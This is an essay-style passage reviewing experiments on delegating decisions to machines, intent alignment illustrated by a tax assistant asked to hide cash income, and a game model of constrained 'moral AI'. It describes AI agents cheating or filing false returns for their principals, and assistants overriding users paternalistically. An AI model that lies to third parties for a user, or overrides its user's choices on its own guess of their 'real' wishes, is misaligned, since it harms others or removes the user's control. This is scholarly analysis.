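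This explanation fits the responders better than the proposers, who specified only one offer in each game and so had no range of cases to reconcile. *Do As I Say, Not As I Do* (2016), which first reported the proposers' results, attributed them to concern for reputation. It argued that people want an agent to reflect well on them because it is a lasting representation of their values. The researchers later thought this unlikely because participants were anonymous and met each counterpart at most once. Those conditions remove any practical benefit of a good reputation, but participants may still have wanted to think well of themselves.

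It may also just be cheaper to take a stand in advance. A responder who refuses an actual offer of two tickets gives up two tickets. A responder filling in a table might think there is only a one in ten chance of such a low offer, so a promise to refuse it costs an average of 0.2 tickets. Let x be the number of tickets offered, q the chance of receiving that offer, and V how much a person values taking a stand against it. If people get this satisfaction as soon as they state their decision, they will refuse

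directly if V > x, but in advance if V > qx.

On this account, the table doesn't make anyone care more about fairness. Researchers could test this by telling some participants that low offers are common and others that low offers are rare. Whether people care more about fairness matters for a taxpayer who tells an assistant in January to declare any cash income, before earning any. The instruction is easy to give in January, but the taxpayer may want to change it in April.

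### Air conditioning in self-driving cars

De Melo and colleagues next tested whether programming a machine makes people more cooperative in a social dilemma. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019) reports five experiments with 1,225 people. Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first, in which 96 Americans played a simulated driving game with three other people. Each time their car stopped, they could turn on the air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off to save energy. Half decided at each of ten stops, and the other half programmed their car in advance.

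People who programmed their cars left the air conditioning off significantly more often, regardless of how selfish or selfless they rated themselves. Participants in the surveys on self-sacrificing cars had been reluctant to have an ethical car themselves, but they stood to lose their lives. Here people stood to lose only some comfort, and such choices arise far more often.

The researchers concluded from the second experiment that programming makes people more cooperative by drawing their attention away from selfish short-term rewards. A driver at a red light is thinking about the heat, while someone programming a car at home can think about what would happen if everyone ran the air conditioning. But nobody in a computer simulation is actually hot, so the temptation to override the program would be stronger in a real car.

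*User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that, in later experiments, people who programmed their cars still cooperated more when they could reprogram them during the game, so the effect did not depend on locking them into their first decision. They also adjusted their programs in response to how the other players behaved. The effect appeared again in an abstract version of the dilemma that did not mention cars. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also reports that people who programmed a vehicle in advance cooperated more than those who interacted directly.

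Automation can also make drivers less considerate. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, 2023), people steered small robotic cars over the internet in a game of chicken, where two cars approach each other on a single lane and the first to swerve gives up the road. Autonomous safety systems weakened the norm of reciprocity, or returning favours. These systems take a decision away from the driver, whereas de Melo and colleagues asked people to make it earlier.

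### Reaching a shared target

The *collective-risk dilemma* is a game about preventing a shared loss, such as damage from climate change. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) put people in Brussels, mostly students, into groups of six and gave each person 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player could contribute 0, 2 or 4 units. If the group contributed at least 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, there was a 90 per cent chance that everyone lost it.

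Some participants chose one of five agents to play for them. Three contributed a fixed amount each round, one contributed only when the others had given little, and one only when the others had given a lot. The researchers labelled the agents with letters to avoid suggesting that any was fair or selfish. Other participants designed their own agent by setting its first contribution and how it would respond to the rest of the group.

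| Players | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| Six people | 8 of 12 |
| Six agents chosen from the list | 13 of 15 |
| Six agents that participants designed | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three agents | 11 of 16 |

Groups of agents playing for people reached the target in 20 of 23 cases, compared with 8 of 12 for groups of people who played directly. With so few groups, this difference could be due to chance. If delegation had no effect, at least four of the seven failures would have fallen among the 12 human groups about one time in six. The human groups also came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers had not assigned people at random to play or delegate.

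The game also rewards selfishness less consistently than a standard social dilemma does. Suppose the other five players contribute 20 units each, for a total of 100. A player who also contributes 20 keeps the other 20 for certain. A player who contributes nothing has a 10 per cent chance of keeping 40, which is worth 4 units on average. A purely selfish player would contribute here, but would contribute nothing if the others would reach 120 without help. A group can therefore fail through poor coordination as well as greed.

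Agents may have helped mainly with coordination. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that an agent is a commitment device, because it follows the plan even when its owner might have been tempted to hold back or worried that the others would. In the air-conditioning game, people cooperated more even when they could change their program, so commitment can't fully explain that result.

Delegation also had drawbacks. Players' earnings varied more when agents took part, and most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. Participants in the die-roll experiments had likewise said they would rather report their own rolls.

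### Tests with language models

The agents in these experiments ran simple programs that did exactly what people specified. A language model has to interpret its instructions, and researchers have not established whether instructing one in advance makes people fairer. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists as a question for future research whether delegating to AI increases or decreases cooperation and honesty.

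The closest test, Tontrup and Sprigman's experiment with ChatGPT, suggests that using ChatGPT could make people less generous. But participants chose whether to involve it, and did not have to draw up a plan for every case.

Other recent experiments concern people who face a machine's decisions. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) found that people became less fair, trusting and cooperative when ChatGPT took over their partner's decision. This matches the lower offers that proposers made to other people's agents in 2018. But the 2026 study *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* found that people can cooperate with language models as readily as with humans if the models act fairly, though not if they act selfishly or altruistically.

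People may also behave more fairly when they know that a machine is learning from them. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool found that people responding to proposals in an ultimatum game gave up money to train an AI to be fair. They became stricter without using the strategy method, since they responded to one proposal at a time. Perhaps people become fairer when they think about how a decision will apply beyond the present case, whether they are filling in a table or setting an example for a machine.

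### Why people might share more but also cheat more

Acting through a machine can therefore make people slightly fairer in one experiment and much less honest in another. The experiments used different tasks and different kinds of instruction. The table compares people who used a human or machine agent with people who acted directly.

| | Principal specifies what to do | Principal names a goal or leaves the decision to an agent |
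|---|---|---|
| Sharing with another person | Slightly more generous (de Melo and colleagues) | Less generous (Hamman and colleagues; Tontrup and Sprigman) |
| Reporting die rolls for money | More cheating (Köbis and colleagues) | Much more cheating (Köbis and colleagues) |

Whether programming a machine in advance makes people fairer seems to depend on the task. A proposer knows that keeping more leaves another person with less, and an equal split is an obvious standard of fairness. The die-roll task has no obvious victim. But people can act unfairly even when the victim is visible. In Hamman and colleagues' experiments, recipients often got almost nothing when principals left the decision to an agent. In Purcell and colleagues' work, principals asked for more misconduct from AI agents than from human ones, even though a charity could lose money.

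The kind of instruction also seems to matter. In both rows of the table, people behaved better when they had to specify what the agent should do. A proposer who wants to keep 18 of the 20 tickets has to program an offer of two, which is as explicit as writing a rule that misreports a die roll.

Yet specifying everything in advance did not make people honest about die rolls. About 25 per cent of those who wrote a rule for each face of the die cheated, compared with 5 per cent of those who reported their own rolls. This suggests that planning for every case does not always strengthen social norms.

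Part of the answer may lie in how people behave without a machine. Since 95 per cent were already honest about their own rolls, programming could hardly have made them more honest, but it could have made them much less so. In the sharing games, direct offers averaged only 6.39 tickets out of 20, which left plenty of room for fairer offers. A cheat who writes rules also has to tell fewer lies, whereas someone filling in a table of possible offers has to make more decisions about fairness.

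A low offer is also not a lie. If people dislike lying themselves more than they dislike being stingy, having a machine lie for them spares them more moral discomfort than having it make a low offer. This would explain why explicit rules increased cheating while explicit offers became slightly more generous. But there is still little direct evidence that using a machine makes people feel less guilty about lying.

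### An experiment that could settle it

Köbis and colleagues did not include people who decided in advance what to report for each face of the die and then reported the rolls themselves. Without such a group, we can't separate the effect of planning ahead from the effect of using a machine. A better experiment would use one task and randomly assign people to four ways of reporting:

- Report each roll as it appears.
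- Write down in advance what to report for each face, then enter those numbers personally.
- Write the same table and give it to a machine, which reports the rolls.
- Set a machine's dial between accuracy and profit.

In each group, the money for false reports would come from the researchers for half the people and from another participant's earnings for the other half. The stakes would have to be high enough that some people cheat when they report each roll as it appears, because otherwise planning ahead could not make anyone more honest.

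If planning ahead strengthens social norms, people who write a table and enter the numbers themselves should cheat less than people who report as they go. If acting through a machine makes cheating feel less wrong, cheating should rise when a machine uses the same table. The dial would show how much a vague instruction adds to cheating, and comparing the two sources of money would show whether a visible victim makes people more honest.

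The experiment would not have to be enormous. Suppose 85 per cent of people are honest in one group and 70 per cent in another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5 per cent threshold, each group would need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.85 × 0.15 + 0.70 × 0.30) / 0.15² ≈ 118 people.

Eight groups of that size would need about 950 people, fewer than de Melo and colleagues recruited for their experiments on self-driving cars. Testing whether a victim changes the effect of using a machine would take several times as many people, because it compares two differences instead of two groups.

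## Which of a principal's wishes an AI should treat as their intent

If people want AI to act ethically, it may seem enough to build AI that does what people want. In steps, the argument is:

1. Principals want their AI to act ethically.
2. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its principal wants.
3. So an intent-aligned AI tries to act ethically.

The second step is Christiano's definition of intent alignment from the AXRP interview, so the argument depends on the first step. Christiano doesn't assert the first step, and Gabriel's point that principals can intend harm counts against it. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) extends this objection to instructions and preferences, and adds that researchers have mostly tried to align AI with a single operator.

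The closest published version of the argument is *Is metaethics unnecessary given intent aligned AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. It considers a superintelligent AI whose only user tells it to "maximize ethical goodness". The user doesn't need a finished ethical theory. If asked, the user would say that ethical goodness doesn't include special terms for friends and family, and that its definition wouldn't change if power corrupted the user. Both answers are therefore part of what the user meant. Any clearly wrong choice would also seem clearly wrong to the user, so the AI would avoid it.

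This is persuasive about that user only because the post assumes the user has good intentions. The first failure it lists comes from a user who is selfish, malicious or shortsighted. Ordinary users also give much less helpful instructions than "maximise ethical goodness". Someone using tax software tells it to prepare a return, so any concern for ethics has to come from a wish they may never have mentioned.

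### Why the first step is doubtful

The self-other asymmetry gives three reasons to doubt that principals want their own AI to act ethically.

A principal's wish for ethical machines may concern only other people's machines. The 2015 car surveys found a mild version of this attitude. A taxpayer with a stronger version wants honest assistants in every household except their own. Their own assistant has no influence over the others, so it can hide the taxpayer's income without going against any of their wishes.

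The taxpayer may also have praised honesty only because it sounded good. In that case, too, an assistant that hid the income would be doing what its principal wanted.

Or the taxpayer may sincerely want to be honest until they see what it costs, like the people with overpowered integrity whom Batson described. This taxpayer has two real wishes. The argument's first step uses "want" to mean a lasting wish for honesty, while its second uses the word to mean whatever the AI treats as the principal's wish when it acts. The conclusion follows only if these are the same.

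All three taxpayers might give a new assistant the same instruction to be honest, and the assistant could not tell from the words alone which of them had written it.

Recent evidence on what people ask of AI doesn't settle which of their wishes it should treat as their intent. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 answers from people in 75 countries who described, in their own words, the principles an AI should follow whatever its task. Of these people, 49 per cent asked for truthfulness, the only value that more than a quarter requested. The rest may care about it too, since the answers averaged only 40 words and probably contain whatever came to mind first.

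But those who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted the AI to voice unpopular views. All of these concern what the AI tells its user. Someone who wants an assistant never to mislead them hasn't said that it should never mislead the tax authority on their behalf. Some respondents also wanted guardrails, while others rejected them.

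### "Always be honest", then "maximise my refund"

Suppose a taxpayer sets up an AI assistant in January and tells it to always be honest. In April, they give it their papers, which include a record of $2,000 in cash earned from weekend repair work, and type "maximise my refund". Leaving that income off the return would raise the refund by $600.

An assistant can follow both instructions by claiming every deduction and declaring the cash. They unavoidably conflict only if the taxpayer adds, "leave out the cash". Before that, the assistant has to decide what the taxpayer wants. It could rely on the latest instruction, the standing statement, the taxpayer's past choices, or a view of what they would endorse on reflection.

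### Following the latest instruction

The AI safety writer Seth Herd defends a version of the first option in *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*. Herd's proposed AI learns what its user tends to mean by what they say and does that, rather than trying to learn what the user wants in general. In *Conflating value alignment and intent alignment is causing confusion*, Herd adds that most practical alignment research already aims at something like this, either following instructions or doing what a particular person wants now.

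An assistant of this kind is easy to correct. People change their minds for good reasons, and a user who has to argue against their own remarks from three months ago is no longer in charge of the software. Attending to what the user means also prevents the worst literal readings of instructions. Gabriel describes an AI that was trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game and kept circling to collect points without finishing the race. A tax assistant that took "maximise" as literally might claim children the user doesn't have.

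But this assistant gives the January statement no weight in the only case where it matters, when the taxpayer explicitly says to leave out the cash. That instruction is clear, so the assistant files a false return.

It could check first. Christiano suggests that an aligned AI should weigh the importance of a decision and its own confidence against the annoyance of a question. Let p be the chance that the assistant has misread the user, L the user's loss if it has, and a the cost to the user of answering a question. The assistant should ask if

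pL > a.

Suppose the assistant is 90 per cent sure that "maximise my refund" means a lawful refund, that a mistake would cost the user $600, and that being asked a question is as bad for the user as losing $1. Acting without asking has an expected loss of $60, so the assistant should ask. But once it is 99.9 per cent sure that the user wants a false return, the expected loss falls to 60 cents and it no longer has a reason to ask. This calculation counts only the user's losses, so it protects users from being misunderstood but doesn't protect other taxpayers.

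Rogero (2025), in *Intent alignment seems incoherent*, doubts that an AI can reliably follow its principal's intent without also acting on the principal's values. Every instruction is ambiguous, and so is every answer to a request for clarification, so at some point the AI has to judge for itself how its principal would resolve a conflict. Rogero argues that an AI that does this well enough ends up acting on the principal's values, and that one that doesn't will eventually resolve a conflict the wrong way. Herd replied that people have few long-term intentions to align with, but that following instructions as people meant them in the short term is still a coherent aim. Rogero answered that the same problem arises in the short term.

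The refund case partly supports Rogero. An assistant can't tell whether "maximise my refund" covers the cash without some idea of how the taxpayer feels about lying. But this doesn't show that obedience leads to ethical behaviour, because the values that Rogero's AI would converge on are the principal's own, which may not be sound. An AI with a perfect model of a dishonest person's values could use it to cheat in the way that person prefers.

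### Keeping to the standing statement

An assistant that gives priority to "always be honest" declares the cash however the taxpayer words the April request. It relies on what the taxpayer said before they stood to gain money by saying otherwise. If the taxpayer made the January statement because they expected to be tempted, ignoring it would defeat its purpose.

People rarely say that their general statements are binding. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that respondents often distinguished between what an AI should do by default and what it should do if asked. Someone who asks for brief answers would be annoyed if the assistant later refused their request for a long one. If a user meant "always be honest" as a default of this kind, an assistant that holds to it when asked to make an exception misreads the user as badly as one that ignores it.

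General statements also cover cases their writers didn't think of. A user who told an assistant to "always be honest" may later want help with a surprise party, which requires telling a friend something false. The assistant has to treat the party as an exception but still apply the rule to the user's tax return, and it can't distinguish the two cases from the wording alone.

A developer could remove some of this uncertainty by having the AI ask at the start, "If you later tell me to say something false to a third party, should I refuse?" A taxpayer who says yes has made a commitment rather than stated a default. The commitment still binds them only as long as they can't switch it off or don't make the effort to.

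### Learning from past choices

The assistant could instead look at what the taxpayer has done, which requires no explicit statement of principle. Gabriel adds that an AI learning this way could react to situations in real time, and that economists have studied the approach thoroughly.

The assistant has the least evidence of a taxpayer's wishes in the cases where it most needs it. Suppose this taxpayer filed five accurate returns while their only income was a salary that their employer reported to the tax authority. Suppose also that 60 of 100 such people would declare cash income if they had any, and 40 would hide it. All 100 would have the same record of accurate returns, so after reading it the assistant should still estimate a 60% chance that this taxpayer would declare cash income.

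If the record does show how the taxpayer behaves under temptation, it may show them at their worst. Gabriel notes that people make choices that harm themselves, sometimes because they are addicted or heavily discount the future. An assistant that had watched someone pad their expenses every April would learn to pad them in advance. Gabriel also objects more generally that facts about what people do cannot establish what they ought to do, so AI can't become ethical just by learning from their choices.

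This matters beyond tax software because many developers train language models on people's choices between two answers, a method called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that such comparisons don't let people separate a personal preference from their view of the public good. Suppose a rater compares a reply that declares the cash with one that finds a way around it. The rater might pick the reply they would want for themselves, or the one they think assistants in general should give. The self-other asymmetry implies that these can differ, but the data would record both as the same kind of preference.

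### Asking what the user would endorse on reflection

The last option is to act on what the taxpayer would want after thinking it over. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) gives a reason to look for people's values rather than their preferences, which depend on their current understanding of their options. It defines values as the criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental", and these are supposed to be what people really care about. A larger refund is usually a means to something else, but a person may value honesty for itself. An assistant that looked for values in this sense would therefore take the January statement more seriously than the April one. It wouldn't always favor honesty, however, since the taxpayer may want the $600 for a sick child, whom they also care about for the child's own sake.

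This approach treats temptation as a passing state and does not require the taxpayer to have stated a principle in advance. It also has some public support. For *Reflection mechanisms as an alignment target*, Landgrebe, Barnes and Hobbhahn (2023) asked 1,000 Americans how an extremely capable AI should get its instructions, and which such AI they would trust. According to *Aligned with who?*, a summary of the survey, the favourite of the five options was an AI that does what it believes will have the best outcome for society. An AI that does what its users would do if they had a very long time to think tied for second with one that asks a wide range of people what they prefer. Following the users' values came fourth, and following the wishes of the company that made the AI came last.

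Survey respondents said they would rather have an assistant serve people's considered views than their present ones, and would rather it served society than either. But the question was about "the people using the assistant", who could easily be other people. As with the car surveys, the answers may not show what respondents want for themselves, especially since they didn't have to give up anything, such as a refund, by answering.

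People may also like reflection because they expect it to confirm their views. The same summary reports that participants in two earlier surveys expected every proposed method of settling moral disagreements, including long thought and expert debate, to arrive at their current view. Hobbhahn, Landgrebe and Barnes (2022), who ran the first survey, found that support weakened when the questions assumed, for example, that people with opposing moral or political beliefs would make the decision. A taxpayer who wants the $600 is in a similar position, because the considered view that the assistant attributes to them is what keeps them from getting it.

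Reflection doesn't guarantee honesty either. A taxpayer who believes that taxes are theft might think about it for a month and only find better arguments for that belief. An assistant that follows the taxpayer's wishes after reflection would then hide the income.

### When a refusal is paternalistic

The taxpayer can also object that the assistant has no right to decide what they "really" want. Lecture notes from Stanford raise the question of when it is appropriate for your wiser self to decide for your less wise one. With a reflective assistant, the wiser self is a prediction made by software. The taxpayer has not done the thinking, so no one can check the prediction.

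Whether a refusal is paternalistic depends on the reason for it. Paternalism means overriding people's choices for their own good. An assistant that declares a taxpayer's cash income because the taxpayer would later regret hiding it is being paternalistic, and the same reasoning would let it block a foolish holiday. Declining to file a false return because it takes money from other people is not paternalistic, and an accountant could decline for the same reason. Defenders of the reflective approach invite the charge of paternalism by trying to derive every refusal from the user's own wishes. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) avoids the charge by proposing that AI agents obey the law, whatever their users would endorse.

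People seem to mind disagreement less when the AI only gives advice. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) had 121 people fill in a questionnaire about their values, then read advice from three chatbots on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a presentation at work. One chatbot recommended the option the participant's values favoured and argued from those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third argued from the participant's values to the opposite option, and participants chose this chatbot most often, 40 per cent of the time.

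When they imagined using the chatbots for new tasks, more participants preferred the one that matched both their values and the option those values favoured. The share who wanted none of the three rose from 12 per cent for a consultation to 38 per cent when the chatbot would act for them. The tasks were hypothetical, and the researchers inferred the favoured option from the questionnaire, so some participants may simply have agreed with the opposite advice. Still, the results suggest that the taxpayer would accept an assistant that said "you told me in January that honesty mattered to you" more readily than one that silently filed the return it thought they would come to prefer.

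### What remains of the argument

The first step is more credible if the assistant makes its user say what they want. In the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, about three-quarters of principals asked for honesty when they had to write out rules or put their request in their own words, even though they were instructing their own agents and had money to gain. A defender of the argument can therefore say that most principals want honesty from their own machines, and that the vague dial obscured this because they could use it without asking for a lie.

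The defender can also question whether the April wish should count as the real one. It shows what the taxpayer wants when $600 is at stake, and it isn't obvious why that moment should outrank all the others. People can also give something up by making a commitment, as Batson's participants did when they let the experimenter flip the coin. If a taxpayer locks an assistant into honesty in January, knowing that it may cost them a refund, that decision is as much evidence of what they want as their later wish to undo it.

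An assistant could respect both wishes by letting the taxpayer cancel the commitment at any time but delaying the change by, say, a week. The commitment would then outlast an evening's temptation, but the taxpayer could still end it after a settled change of mind. The taxpayer would stay in charge, and the software wouldn't have to guess what a wiser version of them would think.

With these replies, the argument holds for principals who want to be honest but might slip. It doesn't hold for the quarter who asked for cheating even when they had to ask explicitly and could gain only a few cents. A taxpayer in that group would decline the lock, answer the direct question with "leave it out", and perhaps say the same after a week's thought. Reading their intent more accurately would only give the assistant stronger evidence that they want a false return.

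## When a constrained machine benefits its owner

Someone who cares only about money may still want an AI that cannot cheat, provided other people can see that it can't. People are more willing to pay in advance or share information when the other side can't take advantage of them. The owner may therefore gain more from the extra business than they lose by giving up chances to cheat.

### A conscience that other people can see

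A *commitment device* makes a promise credible by removing or penalising the option of breaking it. Robert Frank argued in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987) that a conscience can work this way. A blush that reveals a lie is embarrassing at the time, but people known to blush have a great advantage in situations that require trust.

*The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* (Akdeniz and van Veelen, 2021) illustrates this with a game. One player has 3 euros and can keep them or entrust them to a second player. Entrusted money doubles to 6 euros, and the second player decides how much to send back. A selfish second player would send back nothing, so the first player keeps the 3 euros. But if the first player knows that the second would feel bad about sending back less than 4, the first entrusts the money and both gain. The first ends up with 4 euros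 instead of 3, and the second with 2 instead of nothing.

This arrangement is vulnerable to people who only seem trustworthy, who do even better because they receive the 6 euros and keep them all. Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, also reject the game theory behind Frank's account of emotions. But a restriction on software does not depend on how emotions evolved, and it may be harder to fake than a blush. Suppose the taxpayer who does weekend repairs uses an AI agent that cannot keep a deposit for work not done. If customers can verify this, a dishonest repairer can win the same trust only by accepting the same restriction.

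### Two kinds of people and two kinds of AI

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, ask whether demand for such an AI would last. In their model, strangers meet at random and play a single *prisoner's dilemma*, a social dilemma for two people who each cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R, and if both defect, each gets P. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S, where

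T > R > P > S.

Ao and Wu illustrate the model with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if they both cooperate (3 each) than if they both defect (1 each).

Some people are *selfish* and care only about these payoffs. Others are *conditional cooperators*, who get extra satisfaction, b, when both players cooperate. If b = 3, mutual cooperation is worth 6 to them, more than the 5 they would get by exploiting a cooperative partner. Players cannot tell which type a stranger is.

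Suppose a conditional cooperator thinks the other player will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating is then worth q(R + b) + (1 − q)S and defecting is worth qT + (1 − q)P. Cooperating is at least as good if

q(R + b − T) ≥ (1 − q)(P − S), or q ≥ (P − S) / (R + b − T + P − S).

With Ao and Wu's numbers, the threshold is 1 / (3 + 3 − 5 + 1 − 0) = 1/2. Selfish people always defect, so q cannot exceed the share of conditional cooperators in the population. If that share is below half, everyone defects and gets 1, including pairs of conditional cooperators who would both have preferred to cooperate.

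Now each person chooses one of two AIs to act for them. The first can only cooperate, which is all Ao and Wu mean by calling it a "moral AI". The second lets its user cooperate or defect. Neither AI costs anything, and players see each other's AI before they act.

A conditional cooperator who meets a user of the constrained AI knows that cooperation is certain, and so cooperates too. Let x be the share of conditional cooperators, and suppose it is below half and nobody has adopted the constrained AI yet. The first conditional cooperator to adopt it would get R + b from other conditional cooperators and S from selfish people, instead of P from everyone. Adopting is worthwhile if

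x(R + b) + (1 − x)S > P, or x > (P − S) / (R + b − S).

With the same numbers, this cutoff is 1 / (3 + 3 − 0) = 1/6. When conditional cooperators make up between a sixth and a half of the population, the constrained AI therefore produces cooperation that would not otherwise happen.

Not all conditional cooperators adopt the constrained AI, however. If they did, only selfish people would still use the unconstrained AI. A conditional cooperator could then switch back, defend against the selfish people and still cooperate with everyone else. In a population of 100 with 40 conditional cooperators, 28 use the constrained AI.

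Selfish people never adopt the constrained AI in this version of the model. A selfish person could gain by being the first to adopt it, since getting 3 from 40 per cent of people averages 1.2, compared with 1 from universal defection. But once 28 others have adopted it, a selfish person can exploit them for 5 each. Only 12 of the 72 people using the unconstrained AI would respond to a visible promise, so a selfish person no longer gains by making one.

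### How the constrained AI loses its users

Ao and Wu's formulas give the average payoffs below, leaving out the extra satisfaction that conditional cooperators get.

| Conditional cooperators per 100 people | Users of the constrained AI | Payoff to those users | Payoff to other conditional cooperators | Payoff to selfish people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 28 | 1.20 | 1.56 | 2.12 |
| 30 | 16 | 0.90 | 1.32 | 1.64 |
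| 20 | 4 | 0.60 | 1.08 | 1.16 |

Selfish people always do best, because they can exploit anyone whose AI has to cooperate. Ao and Wu assume, as is standard in evolutionary economics, that preferences spread when the people who hold them earn more. The share of conditional cooperators, the people who wanted the constrained AI, therefore falls to a sixth, and by then nobody uses it.

With 40 conditional cooperators, everyone earns more than the payoff of 1 they would get without the AI. Conditional cooperators become rarer only because selfish people gain more than they do. Once conditional cooperators make up less than a third of the population, users of the constrained AI earn less than 1, and keep using it only because they value mutual cooperation for its own sake.

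Without the constrained AI, this population would have kept its 40 conditional cooperators, though all of them would have defected. After the AI is introduced and then disappears, everyone defects again, and only about 17 conditional cooperators are left.

### Restrictions that are hard to see or sometimes fail

In the first of three extensions, players see each other's AI only with probability ρ. The adoption cutoff becomes

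(P − S) / (ρ(R + b − S)).

If people see the AI half the time, the cutoff rises from a sixth to a third. The restriction still prevents the user from defecting when nobody can see the AI, but the user then gains no trust from it. Demand therefore disappears sooner, which leaves more conditional cooperators in the population. With these numbers, the formula holds only if people see the AI more than a third of the time.

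Visibility into today's agents is limited. Under the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard for communication between AI agents, each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that describes its provider and capabilities. Ao and Wu point out that the card does not certify how the agent will behave. Ghumare (2026) explains in *A2A v1.0* that a digital signature can protect the card's integrity, but users must still decide whether to trust the organisation that signed it.

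In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose a stronger guarantee. Their system carries out an agent's action only if the agent supplies a mathematical proof that the action keeps to an agreed contract. In their example, a travel agency's AI arranges a family's trip and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10. It tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the system rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating yet. The agent then requests a rating, which comes back as 5, so the system still blocks the booking, without the family needing to know why the agent chose that hotel.

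This contract also protects the agency. The system holds the agency's 300-euro fee and releases it once the agent has booked the hotels and obtained a visa, so the family can't refuse to pay. In Ao and Wu's model, by contrast, the user of the constrained AI accepts a restriction while the other player remains free to cheat. Ciliberto and colleagues acknowledge, however, that enforcing a contract cannot help if its terms are wrong.

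In Ao and Wu's second extension, everyone can see which AI the other player uses, but the restriction fails with a small probability ε, leaving the user free to defect. The cutoff becomes

(1 − ε)(P − S) / ((1 − ε)(R + b − S) + ε(T − P)).

If the restriction fails one time in ten, the cutoff falls from 16.7 to 15.5 per cent. Other people still trust the AI because it usually has to cooperate, while its user occasionally gets to defect. A small flaw therefore makes the AI more attractive to its owner, as long as failures are rare enough for others to keep trusting it. This is awkward for developers because it gives customers a reason to prefer safeguards that look reliable but sometimes fail. Users may also create flaws themselves. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that someone could defeat some commitment devices by shutting the agent down.

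### The right to refuse to deal

The third extension lets people walk away after seeing each other's AI. If either refuses to deal, both get a payoff o between S and R. Everyone, including selfish people, may then use the constrained AI and refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't. They all get 3, and a selfish person who switched to the unconstrained AI would find no partners and get o. Conditional cooperators no longer earn less than others, and self-interest alone can sustain demand for the constrained AI.

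This outcome is possible but not guaranteed. Suppose o = 0.5. People might continue to deal with everyone, in which case selfish people would exploit users of the constrained AI as before. Or conditional cooperators might all adopt the constrained AI and refuse to deal with selfish people, who would continue to deal with each other. If 10 per cent of people are conditional cooperators, they would average 0.75 and selfish people 0.95, because conditional cooperators would walk away from most encounters. Refusing to deal with selfish people works best when nearly everyone does it. A marketplace that admitted only constrained agents could bring this about, but the restriction would then be compulsory.

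An AI could also have a refusal built into it. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) explains that in an *open-source game*, players submit programs that can read each other's code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) describes a program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. With Ao and Wu's payoffs, its users would get 3 from each other and at least 1 from everyone else, so even selfish people could gain by using it. But two such programs would defect on each other if their code differed by a single character.

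This alternative shows how much Ao and Wu's result depends on an AI that cannot protect its user. In a prisoner's dilemma, "defecting" can mean either cheating an honest partner or defending oneself against a dishonest one. A real agent that never cheated customers could still ask for payment before starting a repair.

But conditional cooperation is not always better for society. *Discriminatory or Samaritan* (2023) models people who interact with AIs as well as each other. When people were slow to change their behaviour, AIs that helped everyone led to more human cooperation than AIs that helped only cooperators. The opposite was true when people changed quickly.

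### What the model leaves out

Ao and Wu's result is a mathematical possibility rather than a forecast, because they don't estimate how many people are conditional cooperators, how strongly those people value cooperation or how long preferences take to change. If that takes generations, AI products will have changed many times before demand disappears. The model also holds each person's preferences fixed during an interaction, so it leaves out the possibility that using a machine makes cheating feel less wrong.

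Experiments only partly support the assumption that people exploit a machine that always cooperates. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Chinese students met a new partner in each of ten rounds and could exchange messages before choosing whether to cooperate. When the partner was an AI that always kept its word, the students often promised to cooperate and then defected, more often than they did with other people. But *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* reports that such exploitation is not universal.

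*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) found much more goodwill towards AI. In the experiment, 234 people played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them against GPT-5.2. Chatting before play raised cooperation with the AI from 49 to 84 per cent, no lower than with a human partner. People tended to cooperate with the AI unconditionally, but with a human only if the human did too. The result may differ from the Chinese one partly because these games were repeated, so defecting could spoil later rounds. Neither experiment directly tests Ao and Wu's model, because in both the AI was an opponent, not the representative of a person who would lose money.

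Repeated dealings can also make restraint profitable. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models sellers and buyers who trade repeatedly through AI agents. An offer above the buyer's limit can damage later business, even if the buyer rejects it. Xie cites a field experiment in which customers who saw a deep discount on an item they had recently paid more for ordered 14.8 per cent less over the next 28 months.

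A seller who can prove restraint may therefore gain from it, but only if the proof covers what the buyer doubts. Suppose both agents follow a rule that the buyer should keep 20 per cent of a product's value. If the seller's agent values the product at $100 and the buyer's agent values it at $90, the seller's agent will ask for $80 and the buyer's agent will pay at most $72. Proving that the seller's agent followed the rule won't produce a deal, because the agents disagree about the value.

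### When nobody can return the favour

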